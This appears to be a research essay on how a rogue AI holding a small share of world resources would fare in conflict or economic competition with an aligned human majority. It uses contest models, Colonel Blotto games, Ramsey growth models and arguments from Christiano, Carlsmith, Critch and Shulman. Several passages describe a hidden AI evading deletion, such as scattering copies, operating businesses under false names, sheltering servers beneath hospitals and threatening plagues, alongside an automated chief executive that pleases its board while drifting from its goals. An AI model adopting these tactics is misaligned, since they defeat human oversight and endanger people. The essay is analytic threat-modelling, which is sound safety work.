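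A taste for consumption makes no difference to how hard an AI with 1% of the resources fights. The last unit of effort it puts into guns is worth about 8.1 units of butter in expectation, because the AI is so small compared with what it stands to win. Keeping that unit for production would yield at most one unit of butter. A taste for consumption would change the decision only if it weighed heavily against fighting, and here it favors fighting because that yields more butter in expectation.

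*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses the same logic in a model of an AI that wants only to make paperclips, which take the place of butter. The AI can also invest in power, meaning the ability to take resources from anyone weaker. It values power only as a means but still chooses as much as it can, and the danger to humans comes from that investment.

The table compares three kinds of rogue AI at m = 1. The first two enjoy consumption, but one loses its own output if defeated, while the other keeps it. The third has no other use for its resources.

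| AI's resource share (ρ) | Enjoys consumption, could lose its output | Enjoys consumption, own output safe | No other use for its resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 20% | 45% | 38% | 45% |
| 25% | 50% | 38% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% | 71% |

Single-mindedness helps the AI only in the lower rows. An AI that held half the world's resources and valued consumption would put half of them into guns. If it had no other use for them, it would put in everything, and its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 71%. But an AI that already held half the world's resources would be a frightening opponent on either assumption, and Christiano had a small rogue AI in mind.

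In Christiano's example, the AI gets 10% with only 1% of the world's resources because the majority holds back from fighting, since making more weapons would mean producing less of the other things it wants. Human criminals who had 1% of the resources and wanted yachts would get the same 10%, provided they were willing to wait for the yachts.

Food is different because people can't postpone eating. If the gang had to spend half of its resources on staying alive, it could put only 0.5% of the world's resources into guns. The majority would arm a little less in response, and the gang would win about 7% of the time. So an AI with no running costs does have an edge over equally poor humans, of about three percentage points in this case. It would lose some of that edge if it had needs it couldn't postpone, such as a large electricity bill just to keep itself running.

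### A floor under the majority's consumption

The majority also has needs that can't wait, but in the model so far, it can put all of its resources into the conflict for as long as the conflict lasts. More realistically, the majority has a consumption floor, a fraction c of its resources that it cannot or will not divert from human welfare. The most it can put into the conflict is then (1 − c)(1 − ρ).

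The effect on the AI's odds is easy to bound. Compared with a majority that spends everything, a floor multiplies them by at most

(1/(1 − c))^m

At m = 1, a floor of 50% doubles the AI's odds of winning, and a floor of 90% has the same effect as the majority's restraint in Christiano's example. The table shows the AI's chance of winning when the majority spends everything above its floor.

| Consumption floor (c) | ρ = 1%, m = 1 | ρ = 1%, m = 2 | ρ = 10%, m = 1 | ρ = 10%, m = 2 |
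|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.01% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.04% | 18% | 4.7% |
| 75% | 3.9% | 0.2% | 31% | 16% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 1.0% | 53% | 55% |

Even if the majority set a generous floor and kept half of its resources for itself, it would still have almost fifty times as much to fight with as an AI that held 1% of all resources.

An AI with 10% is more dangerous, because it reaches parity when the majority's floor is 89%. If the floor is higher, the majority is the weaker side, and a more decisive contest puts it at a greater disadvantage, as the bottom row shows.

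A floor only matters if the majority would otherwise go below it. A majority that maximizes its own butter spends 9.1% of its resources on fighting an AI with 1%, so a floor constrains it only when c exceeds 91%. Against an AI with 10%, it spends 24%, and the floor begins to matter at 76%. A majority that regards defeat as much worse than losing its property would want to spend more, so a lower floor would constrain it.

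A majority might fight at a tenth of its strength because it can't spare more, or because it has decided that more isn't worth it. The AI's chance of winning is about the same either way. But a majority that chose to hold back can change its mind when the danger becomes obvious, whereas one that can't spare more has to find a way to feed people with fewer resources before it can fight harder.

### How much depends on decisiveness

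Most of the figures so far are for m = 1, and the AI's prospects worsen quickly as m rises. The next table gives its chance of winning if it spends everything against a majority that has no floor and maximizes its own butter. The cut-off is the share of resources below which an AI spends everything if it enjoys consumption and would lose its output in defeat.

| Decisiveness (m) | Cut-off | AI's chance at ρ = 1% | Share of its own resources the majority spends at ρ = 1% | AI's chance at ρ = 10% |
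|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 24% | 11% | 44% |
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 9% | 32% |
| 2 | 33% | 3% | 6% | 17% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 1.4% | 4% | 10% |

The majority is safer at m = 2 than at m = 1 and also puts fewer resources into fighting. In a decisive contest, a moderate lead in guns almost guarantees victory, so the majority builds that lead and uses the rest of its resources for production. The limiting case is Lanchester's equations, a 1916 model of battle in which the larger force always wins if both sides fight equally well. Hirshleifer treats them as the ratio form with m raised to infinity.

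Hirshleifer held that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only if the conflict is decisive enough. An AI's chance of winning equals its share of the resources when the decisiveness m is about 3 for an AI with 10%, or about 3.7 for an AI with 1%. Below those values the AI's chance is higher than its share, though for an AI with 1% it falls from 10% at m = 1 to only 1.4% at m = 3.

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions in 2007, even for ordinary wars. The square-root rule is exact for m = 1 and should be quoted with that condition.

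High decisiveness also produces an exception to the finding that tastes don't matter. Suppose an AI has 1% of the resources, its own output is safe, and the majority is armed to meet an attack. Once m is above about 3.6, the AI can expect to win less butter by attacking than it could make by leaving the majority alone. An AI that enjoys consumption would rather produce, but one with no use for butter gives up nothing by attacking, so it would attack anyway, with about a 1% chance of success.

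## Would a rogue AI really give up nothing, and how much must the majority spend on people?

In the models so far, the rogue AI can put its whole budget into the conflict because it has no other use for it, while the majority holds back because it has people to look after. Both premises are probably exaggerated. The AI must spend part of its budget to keep itself running, and it may already have something it doesn't want to lose. The majority could keep everyone alive on far less than it now spends on them.

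### The AI's running costs

Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight AI chips, draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, which costs about $7,000 a year at industrial electricity prices. The server itself sold for roughly $300,000, so if it lasts five years, wear costs another $60,000 a year. An AI that owned its servers could stop replacing them for a while and spend that money on the conflict, but one that rented them could not, because the rent already covers wear. An AI might instead steal computing time, but it would lose that as soon as the owner noticed.

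Without employees, a rogue AI doing the same work as an AI company would save only between a seventh and a quarter of the cost, judging by two Chinese AI companies that went public in January 2026. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, MiniMax spent 15% of its total on staff and 57% on computing in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent 23% on staff and 62% on computing in the first half of that year.

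A rogue AI would probably need some people anyway. Somebody has to replace broken chips, sign leases and open bank accounts, and until robots can do the physical work, the AI has to pay human wages. Those wages buy food and housing, so a rogue AI would also be paying for some human consumption.

Concealment may well be the largest cost, and it is the hardest to estimate. An AI in hiding would have to scatter copies over many small accounts, keep spares in case someone found the others, pay middlemen, and leave chips idle when heavy use would attract attention. Under the square-root rule for m = 1, an AI with 1% of the world's resources has a 10% chance of winning. That chance would fall to 7% if upkeep and hiding took half of its budget, and to 3% if they took nine tenths.

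### An AI with something to lose

Running costs shrink the AI's budget, but only its goals could give it a reason to hold back what is left. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an AI's best plan for taking over the world with its best alternative. The AI's choice depends on how satisfied it would be without a takeover, how much it would value a successful one, how much it dislikes what a takeover would require, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad a failed attempt would be.

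Carlsmith assumes that the AI weighs these roughly by expected value. Let S be the value of its best peaceful option, F the value of a failed attempt, and A the value of success minus whatever the AI dislikes about getting there. It attacks only if pA + (1 − p)F is greater than S, which means that its chance of winning must satisfy

p > (S − F)/(A − F)

If failure means deletion, we can set F at 0 and A at 1. The AI then attacks only if p is greater than S. An AI with a 10% chance of winning would attack only if peace were worth less than a tenth as much to it as ruling the world.

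How much a rogue AI gives up by attacking depends on how quickly its wants are satisfied as it gains resources. Suppose the majority would let it keep its 1% of the world's resources. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible gets about 1% of the maximum from that, so it attacks. If value grows with the square root of resources, 1% gives it 10% of the maximum, and it is almost exactly indifferent between attacking and keeping its share. If it mainly wants to prove a particular theorem and already has enough computing power to do so, it would risk a great deal by attacking for very little gain.

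Carlsmith discusses a case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world to check and recheck that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith finds the example silly but instructive, because the plan makes sense only if the AI gives up practically nothing by taking over. If the AI had one more motive, the plan would no longer make sense. A person who wanted one paperclip and a week with the family would not leave home for a month of hacking and construction to be slightly surer about the paperclip.

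The prize may also be worth less once the AI has fought for it. Carlsmith compares the AI to someone who would happily accept a flourishing kingdom but could take it only by bombing it flat. A later version of Carlsmith's framework describes an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, with an even chance of getting away with it. Even if she succeeds, she has to spend the money in another country under a false name, so she should compare her present job with the life of a rich fugitive. Similarly, a war over data centres might destroy many of them. If the war halved the value of winning, an AI with a 10% chance of victory would attack only if peace was worth less than a twentieth of an undamaged world.

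Carlsmith mainly objects that the classic arguments for AI takeover assume an AI so powerful that it could win easily and in many different ways, which an AI with 1% of the resources could not. For an AI that powerful, p is close to 1, so the consequences of failure hardly matter and almost any ambition is enough to motivate a takeover attempt.

But S may be close to zero for a different reason. An AI that has escaped human control can usually expect people to delete it when they find it, which leaves it no peaceful option to give up. Even an AI with modest wants would then put all its resources into fighting. The majority could change this by offering it something worth keeping, but that would have little effect on an AI whose values overlap so little with human ones that it wants nothing people would let it do.

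### Forces that stay at home

Colonel Blotto games can be used to calculate how the opportunity cost of fighting changes what each side does. In the standard game, two players with fixed budgets simultaneously divide their forces among several battlefields. Whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it, and a player's payoff is the total value of the battlefields won. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) traces the game to the French mathematician Émile Borel in 1921. One of its examples is a factory operator who must decide which of twenty-five control loops to watch while an attacker decides which to attack.

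Only victories count in this game. Forces left at home are worthless, so neither side ever gains by saving any.

Having many battlefields helps the AI. In a single all-pay auction, the majority can easily outbid an AI with 1% of the world's resources. But if there are a hundred battlefields and the AI could send everything to any one of them, the majority would need to commit more than 1% to each, and the total would be more than it owns. It has to leave some battlefields with weaker defenses and prevent the AI from predicting which ones.

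The equilibrium is easiest to find in a variant that Paarporn and Marden call the General Lotto game, where each side only has to keep to its budget on average. The majority draws its force for each battlefield at random, with every amount from zero to twice its average equally likely. Each unit the AI sends then adds the same amount to its chances wherever it goes, and the share of the battlefields it can expect to win is its budget divided by twice the majority's:

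ρ/(2(1 − ρ))

For an AI with 1% of the resources, this is about 0.5%.

In 2010, the economists Brian Roberson and Dmitriy Kvasov changed one assumption of the game by letting unused forces keep their value. According to Kaźmierowski (2024), in *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs*, they found that if the two budgets are not too unequal, every solution of the new game corresponds to exactly one solution of the old game. Kaźmierowski extends this link to games in which forces come in whole units, with any budgets and more general costs. Kaźmierowski first adds each side's costs to the other side's payoff. This doesn't change either side's best choice, because neither controls what the other spends, but it makes one side's gain exactly the other's loss. Saving then works like an extra battlefield, where a side sends the forces it doesn't want to use and gets back what they would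 have cost.

In Kaźmierowski's computed examples, both sides have the same budget, and they send fewer units when each unit is worth more at home. With four battlefields and 40 units per side, they send only 8 units when a unit kept at home is worth 0.4 of the value of a victory, and 20 when it is worth 0.19.

The Lotto variant can handle the very unequal budgets of a rogue AI and an aligned majority. Let the majority value all the battlefields together at v, its stake multiple, and each unit of resources it keeps at 1. The AI spends everything. Suppose the majority's forces range from zero to h, where h is the resources needed to send the largest force to every battlefield. The AI contests a fraction q of the battlefields and draws its forces there from the same range.

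One more unit gains the majority vq/h. It is willing to vary its forces only if that gain equals the unit's cost, so q = h/v. The AI's spending is qh/2, which has to equal ρ. This gives

h = √(2vρ)

and q = √(2ρ/v). The AI wins half of the battlefields it contests, so its share is

√(ρ/(2v))

With ρ at 1% and v at 1, the AI wins about 7% of the battlefields, fourteen times as many as in the standard game. The majority sends about 7% of the world's resources instead of 99%.

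A small AI would hardly ever want to save anything, as in the guns-and-butter models. At these values, if it values the whole prize as much as the majority does, spending one more unit wins it battlefields worth about seven units. So when unspent resources keep their value, the richer side is the one that holds back.

Both versions of the game can describe the same majority at different stages. Mortar shells have no civilian use, so a country that has already made them gives up no civilian goods by firing them. Electricity, chips and working hours do have civilian uses. A majority would probably hold back when deciding how much to set aside for defence, then commit everything it had set aside.

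### What people need and what they are used to

How much the majority could set aside depends on which standard of living it protects. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 per person per day, in 2021 prices and adjusted for differences in the cost of living. World output per person, measured the same way, is about $21,000 a year, so keeping everyone at the line would take roughly 5% of it. Life at that line is very hard, and the estimate assumes no waste or favouritism in distribution. Keeping everyone at the bank's line for upper-middle-income countries, $8.30 a day, would take about 14%.

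Present living standards cost far more. According to the World Bank's national accounts data, households spend a little over half of world output on consumption, and governments spend about another sixth, mostly on services such as schools, hospitals and police. Excluding military spending, the total is roughly 70%. Most of the rest is investment, which the majority could divert only by letting its buildings and machines wear out and giving up growth.

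Voters may want to protect an even larger share of output. The world spent about 2.5% of its output on armed forces in 2024. NATO's members agreed in 2025 to raise defence and related spending to 5% by 2035, and several found even that hard to accept. Voters have accepted much higher spending in wars for survival, but a rogue AI might never look like an invading army. If people refused to spend more than 5% of output on this conflict, they would in effect be protecting the other 95%.

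At m = 1, an AI with 1% of the resources would have about a 17% chance of winning against a majority that could spend only 5%, which is what voters accept in peacetime. Its chance would fall to about 3% if the majority diverted its investment to the conflict but protected present living standards. Cutting living standards to subsistence would lower it only to about 1%, and would mean terrible hardship for billions of people. A government would therefore do better to persuade people early to divert investment than to plan for rationing.

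Shares of output are only a rough guide, because a bakery can't quickly be turned into a data centre, and household savings on restaurant meals don't immediately produce more security engineers.

### How much computing power could the majority move?

Computing power is easier to redirect. Companies can switch chips from serving customers to searching for intruders within the same day. The share of their computing power that AI companies use for research is a rough measure of how much they could redirect without users noticing.

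| Company and period | Computing for research and training | Computing for serving users | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

These figures come from Epoch AI's breakdown. The two Chinese companies published theirs in their listing documents, but Epoch AI worked out Anthropic's from press reports, so Anthropic's figures are less certain. Serving users took about 40% of Anthropic's computing budget, whereas roughly 70% of world output goes to consumption.

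The balance between research and serving may have shifted since. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, for research and serving combined, rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue rose from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion. At the 2025 rate of 60 cents per dollar of revenue, serving users would have cost $9.8 billion, more than the whole bill, so serving must have become cheaper per dollar earned. But because revenue grew about fourteenfold while computing spending grew less than fourfold, serving's share of that spending could easily have risen well above 40%.

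Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10% to 15%. If they all gave research the same share of their computing power as Anthropic did in 2025, their research used less than 30% of the world total. This could still be more than twenty times as much as a rogue AI with 1% would have. Companies that diverted it to defence would delay their next models, some of which might have helped. The other half or more of the world's AI computing power belongs to many owners, and getting them to act together would take agreements or laws.

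Some of the AI capacity used to serve people runs hospitals' software or already protects networks, so it isn't all consumption. A majority that switched it off to fight a rogue AI might end up weaker.

### Would people just spend it on themselves?

AI that served people well would make the majority much richer, and people could use the extra wealth for defence or for themselves. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has argued that people will mostly use aligned AI to raise their own consumption. Barnett points to official survey data from 2019 in which the median American household spent 3.1% of its money on gifts and charity and nearly all the rest on itself. Barnett adds that people today are many times richer than their ancestors but still care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. Most people also keep eating meat, even if many admit they dislike what it does to animals.

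One reply is that selfish wants will be easy to satisfy once everyone is much richer. After paying for houses, holidays and medical care, people would spend most of what is left on aims that can absorb any amount of money, such as moral causes. Barnett doubts this, because it isn't obvious that people today give away a larger share of their income than their poorer ancestors did.

This difference greatly affects how much of its output the majority would consume. If AI raised output a hundredfold and people were content with ten times what they consume now, consumption would fall from 70% of output to 7%. If their wants grew as fast as their income, it would stay at 70%. American experience so far favors Barnett. Household consumption rose from about 61% of American output in 1960 to about 68% in 2024, while output per person more than tripled. But a tripling is weak evidence about what would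 happen after a hundredfold increase. Some wants, such as a house on a particular beach, can also never be satisfied for everyone.

Barnett asked whether people would pursue moral ideals, but even selfish people also have good reason to pay for defence against a rogue AI, because their own survival is at stake. A household that gives 3% of its money to others still buys locks and insurance. Each person may, however, hope that others will pay first. Barnett's argument is more worrying for Christiano's original question, about influence over the long-run future. People who want a comfortable life might spend very little on influencing what happens to distant galaxies, and an AI that cares only about those galaxies could get most of them without hurting anybody.

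### Costs that are not consumption

People are also a burden in a conflict because they are physically fragile, which Christiano lists as one way the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on, and people could not make the same threats against it. Christiano noted that machines could also be the more vulnerable side, because they need a lot of complicated infrastructure.

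In a 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition, Carlsmith gives a related example of a guard hired to protect someone's children. The guard can be as strong as any attacker, but the children are as easy to hurt as before. Similarly, an aligned majority could have AI systems as good as its enemy's and still have to keep eight billion people alive.

Money can buy much of that protection. Spending $100 per person on masks, air filters, vaccines and food stores would cost about 0.7% of a year's world output, and $1,000 per person would cost about 7%. The majority can afford either, but it has to protect people everywhere, while the AI can choose where to attack. Each improvement in defence may also cost far more than the AI needs to spend to get around it. In the most extreme case, Christiano thought it would be workable to put people into some form of storage and revive them later,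 though most of them would hate the idea.

Persuasion is harder to guard against with money. If aligned AI systems do what people want, an enemy can interfere with those systems by changing what people want. People could avoid this by talking to others only under very controlled conditions, but that would limit their contact with one another, and a bigger defence budget wouldn't make up for the loss. Christiano expected people to accept physical isolation from danger more readily than isolation from one another.

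Making its AI systems safe also puts the majority at a disadvantage. People who work on AI safety call this an alignment tax, and Carlsmith separates two kinds. One comes from the technical work of getting an AI to pursue the intended goals at all. The other comes from the goals themselves, for example if they rule out lying and stealing.

The majority can use its resource advantage to offset the technical tax. If the tax makes each unit of the majority's effort count for 20% less, Christiano's majority, which spends a tenth of its resources, faces an 11% chance of losing instead of 9%. Spending 12.5% of its resources would bring the chance back down to 9%. A rogue AI building a stronger successor would presumably face some of this tax too, because it would need the successor to share its goals. Extra resources help the majority less if safety takes time, for example if it has to test each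 system for six months while the rogue AI uses its own at once. More testers can shorten some of the work, but some problems only show up after months of use.

Caution puts the majority at a similar disadvantage. Carlsmith suggests that agents who reflect less may have an advantage even when they make mistakes by their own standards. The majority can hire any number of advisers, but a parliament still needs time to debate and vote.

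The majority can sometimes make up for moral limits on its tactics by spending more money. A government that refuses to cut the power to a whole city can pay inspectors to search the city's data centres one at a time, which is slower and more expensive but may work just as well. But if the AI's servers are in the basement of a hospital, and the only way to stop them in time would kill the patients upstairs, more money won't help. The majority would have to accept the deaths or let the AI go on running.

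Threats can create the same problem on a larger scale. Christiano imagined agents with 1% of the world's influence who threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. Those who hold the other 99% can't copy this strategy, because they want to keep the world they would be threatening to destroy. Their money helps only if it can stop the AI from carrying out the threat, for instance by guarding the laboratories that could make a plague or by finding the AI before it has one.

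## What happens over time if one side consumes and the other reinvests?

A rogue AI with 1% of the world's resources could put off fighting, run businesses under false names, and invest all the profits in more computing power while the majority spends part of its income on living well. In time the AI might become the richer side without attacking anyone. Whether this happens depends mostly on how fast the majority's consumption grows.

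### Parity in 46 years, or never

Suppose that everyone's resources earn 30% a year, compounded continuously, so that a dollar becomes about $1.35 in a year if its owner reinvests everything. World output now grows by about 3% a year, so this example assumes that AI has sped up the economy enormously. The rogue AI starts with 1% of all resources and reinvests all its income. After t years it has

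0.01 · e^(0.3t)

The majority starts with 99% and consumes a third of its income. If it always consumes a third, its wealth grows at 20% a year instead of 30%, and after t years it has

0.99 · e^(0.2t)

The AI's resources start at 1/99 of the majority's, and this ratio grows by 10% a year. The two sides are equal when e^(0.1t) = 99, so t = ln(99)/0.1, or about 46 years.

Now suppose that the majority goes on consuming the same amount as in the first year. A third of a 30% return is 10%, so it spends a tenth of its initial wealth every year. To pay for this out of returns of 30%, it has to set aside a third of its wealth, or 0.33. The other 0.66 can compound untouched, just as the AI's resources do, and the majority has

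0.66 · e^(0.3t) + 0.33

The 0.33 soon becomes negligible. The AI's share then settles at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.66), or about 1.5%, and the AI never catches up.

In intermediate cases, where consumption grows at a rate g, the majority has to set aside its first year's consumption divided by (0.3 − g), and only the rest is available to compete with the AI in the long run.

| Yearly growth of the majority's consumption | Part of its wealth the majority must set aside | AI's eventual share |
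|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 15% | 67% | 2.9% |
| 19% | 91% | 10% |
| 20% | 100% | Nearly everything, with parity after 46 years |

The bottom row shows a majority that always consumes a third of its income. Its consumption can grow at 19% a year, so it sacrifices little, and the AI still ends up with only a tenth of the world.

Fixed consumption is the better assumption if people mostly want things they can have enough of, such as food, housing, medical care and comfort. It also looks more plausible the longer growth continues. A majority that always consumes a third of its income raises its consumption about 9,800-fold in the 46 years before parity, so someone who spent $15,000 a year at the start would be spending $147 million a year by the end.

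A fixed fraction is the better assumption if people compete for status or for scarce places to live, or if the population grows as fast as its wealth. Barnett's view that people's wants keep up with their income and the American record since 1960 also support this assumption. But in this example the majority's wealth grows as much in about six years as American output per person did over that whole period, so the record covers only the beginning of the majority's growth.

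People's consumption might keep pace for a while and then level off. If it leveled off after ten years, at seven times what it was at the start, the AI's share would settle at 4%. If it leveled off after 20 years, at 55 times, the share would settle at 10%.

The 46-year figure also depends on the rate of return and on how much the majority consumes. At a return of 5%, parity would take 276 years. At a return of 30%, it would take 22 years if the majority always consumed 70% of its income, roughly the share of output that people consume today. If the majority instead consumed a fixed amount equal to 70% of its initial income, the AI's share would level off at 3.3%.

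The AI also has to spend on upkeep and hiding. If the majority always consumes a third of its income, the AI's share of total wealth grows only if these expenses take less than a third of the AI's income. If they took half, the AI's wealth would grow at 15% a year and the majority's at 20%, so the AI's share would shrink.

### The most patient owner

Economists have studied a version of this question since 1928, when Frank Ramsey considered a society whose members differ in patience, meaning how heavily they discount future enjoyment. Ramsey expected it to split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved that such an economy has only one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

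People save when the return on capital is higher than their discount rate, and run down their savings when it is lower. As patient people accumulate capital, each additional unit earns less. The return falls until it equals the discount rate of the most patient household, which is too low for anyone else to keep saving.

The proof assumes a fixed number of households that live forever, foresee all prices and cannot influence them. Each has a constant discount rate, and one is strictly more patient than all the others. There is one good, which households can either consume or use as capital, and extra capital brings diminishing returns. Nobody can borrow, and nobody steals or fights.

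Becker's theorem describes the steady state but doesn't show that the economy ever reaches it. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that if time runs continuously, the economy does reach it, and the most patient household owns everything after a finite number of years. The economy may not reach it when time moves in steps, for example when people decide once a year. Mitra and Sorger list examples in which the economy cycles or behaves chaotically, in which impatient households go on holding some capital from time to time, and one in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

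The more patient side doesn't always end up with everything, either. *Pareto-Optima for a Generalized Ramsey Model* (2019) points to variants by Lucas and Stokey (1984) and Sarte (1997) in which the outcome is less extreme. In Lucas and Stokey's variant, people become less patient as they consume more, and in Sarte's, the tax rate rises with income. An AI that consumes nothing would never become less patient through consumption, but a government that could find the AI's assets could still tax it.

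An AI that saves everything for a distant goal behaves much like one of Ramsey's households with a discount rate of zero, although those households want to consume and the AI does not. The growth example above fits a simple model of impatience. If returns are constant, there are no wages, and each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, a household always consumes a fraction of its wealth equal to its discount rate. A majority that consumes a tenth of its wealth each year therefore discounts the future at 10%. In this model, the AI's resources gain on the majority's at a rate equal to the difference in discount rates, whatever the return. If the majority discounted at 1%, the AI would take 460 years to reach parity.

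The model may also understate how badly impatient people would fare, because in it they can always fall back on their wages. In Carlsmith's 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition, human labour eventually becomes uncompetitive for almost every kind of work. People who had consumed their capital would then have neither wages nor savings. Mitra and Sorger describe a related result by Truman Bewley for an economy in which people can borrow freely. After a finite time, everyone except the most patient household consumes nothing, because they have already spent their future wages.

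### Is the advantage only one-time?

Over the long run, only the resources that the majority devotes to long-term aims count in its competition with the AI. This is why Christiano thought that an AI gets only a one-time advantage from caring more about the long term.

Whether Ramsey's reasoning supports this depends on whether anyone in the majority is as patient as the AI. Suppose that a tenth of the majority's resources belong to people who are, and who reinvest everything, while the others always consume a third of their income. The patient people's resources grow at the same rate as the AI's. The AI's share of the world rises for some decades and then settles at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%. The impatient people's share shrinks towards zero, and most of what they lose goes to the patient people.

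Humans can keep pace with an AI that reinvests its income only if somebody on the human side saves as much as the AI does. This might be a foundation or a national investment fund with rules against spending, and it wouldn't have to start very large. A fund that held 1% of the world's resources and reinvested everything would stay level with an AI that held 1%. But if every human always consumes a third of their income, the AI's advantage compounds for as long as the growth lasts.

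Wei Dai objected that much of the universe's potential value can be lost even if the AI gains an advantage only once. For example, if the majority devotes a tenth of its resources to the long term, the AI ends up with nine times its original share, and if the majority devotes only a hundredth, the AI ends up with half of everything. Wei Dai also wasn't sure that the advantage would come only once.

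The underlying disagreement was about what aligned AI systems would do for their owners. Wei Dai thought that an AI that defers to people would go along with their mistakes, including overspending on the present, whereas an unaligned AI would defer to no one. Christiano replied that people can give quite broad instructions. Someone might ask for money and continued control over it, or simply for influence to use later, and an AI could follow that instruction by saving and investing as shrewdly as any rival.

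Much then depends on whether people would give such an instruction and stick to it. Christiano's greater worry was that people would hand their resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. That would be worse than consuming the resources, because it would add to the other side's resources as well as reducing the majority's.

### Firms that only accumulate

The majority may also contain organisations that save everything and serve nobody. In a 2021 story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, companies hand their management to AI systems and trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside. The web then uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people depend on, even though no AI has escaped and the companies' boards have approved every step.

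Critch argued that organisations that seek only to acquire more resources tend to beat those with other goals, such as good relationships between parents and children. Christiano asked why a company that served its shareholders would ever stop doing so. It too would automate, trade and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition would force it to save a great deal, but would not determine what its owners eventually did with the proceeds.

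Critch and Christiano agreed that looking after people takes very few resources in the long run, but they disagreed about the early years. Critch imagined a company whose board holds regular meetings to correct its automated chief executive. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cancels them, though every board wishes the others would keep theirs. Critch saw this as a failure to bargain, which better-aligned AI would not automatically fix. Christiano thought that a chief executive that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants is a typical example of a misaligned AI.

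The speed of the drift would depend on how much the meetings slowed a company's growth. If they lowered it from 30% a year to 28%, a rival that started at the same size and skipped them would take 35 years to become twice as large. If they halved the company's growth, the rival would be ten times as large after 15 years. Critch's worry therefore depends on human oversight slowing growth substantially, which it may well do if AI systems make decisions in seconds and directors need a week.

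Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, sided with Christiano. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produce roughly two fifths of the world's output and have an even larger share of its AI and computing industries, and their governments can regulate companies within their borders. Shulman argued that if AI advisers honestly told these governments that a race would kill them, they would have strong reason to stop it, and that they could sacrifice a lot for safety and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. He allowed that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries catch up with the great powers before those powers acted. Critch still estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and about a 3% chance that one party would take over the world.

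Companies of this sort would make the majority's resource share misleading. If companies that served nobody held a third of the majority's 99%, those resources would do little to help people in a conflict, and the companies might not stay neutral.

### Values that want growth itself

The same logic looks bleaker over millions of years. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. Agents that spend part of their resources on things they enjoy lose ground to agents that spend everything on competing. Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits succeed.

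Carlsmith's talk describes the purest form of this worry, which Carlsmith calls locust-like values. A paperclip maximiser wants resources so that it can eventually make paperclips, whereas a locust wants only to grow and burn through resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, which a paperclip maximiser would consider a terrible waste of potential paperclips.

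This means no deal can stop locusts from racing. Two sides that both want to use a galaxy can agree not to ruin it in a race, because both would lose. A locust loses nothing if the galaxy is ruined, because it wants the race itself. It would also refuse to limit an arms race, because it likes having weapons.

Carlsmith conceded during questions that the example is slightly unfair, because it picks the values most likely to beat ours. Nobody has shown that anything would come to hold them. But Carlsmith thought competition would push ordinary values in that direction, since an agent that starts to value growth for its own sake may gain a small edge over those that don't. Preventing this would mean stopping such agents from arising or becoming powerful, and Carlsmith found the amount of control this might take frightening in itself.

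Shulman had already argued on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) that the edge would be tiny. Shulman compared Locusts, who care only about spreading quickly, with Eudaimonians, who want worthwhile lives. He expected the Eudaimonians to be almost exactly as competitive, because they can also spread at close to the maximum speed and put off most of the worthwhile living until they have settled somewhere.

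Physics partly supports this argument. A ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light needs about three and a half times as much kinetic energy to reach 99.9%, and it arrives less than 1% sooner. The Eudaimonians would need to match the energy the Locusts use only for the ships at the front, while people used the resources behind them to live well. On a trip of ten light years, the faster ship gains about a month. But on a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, it gains about 23,000 years, so a small difference in speed could still decide who gets the most distant places if the first to arrive keeps them.

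Whether the first to arrive keeps a galaxy depends on how easy it is to defend once settled. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%. On that view, leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Asked for reasons, the commenter replied that places in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever got there first could defend them with a small fraction of what they held, unless an attacker used far more.

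Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that describes a physical disadvantage for invaders. An invasion fleet has to slow down as it arrives, so it must carry its braking fuel the whole way. While it brakes, its exhaust points at the defenders and may be visible to them for thousands of years.

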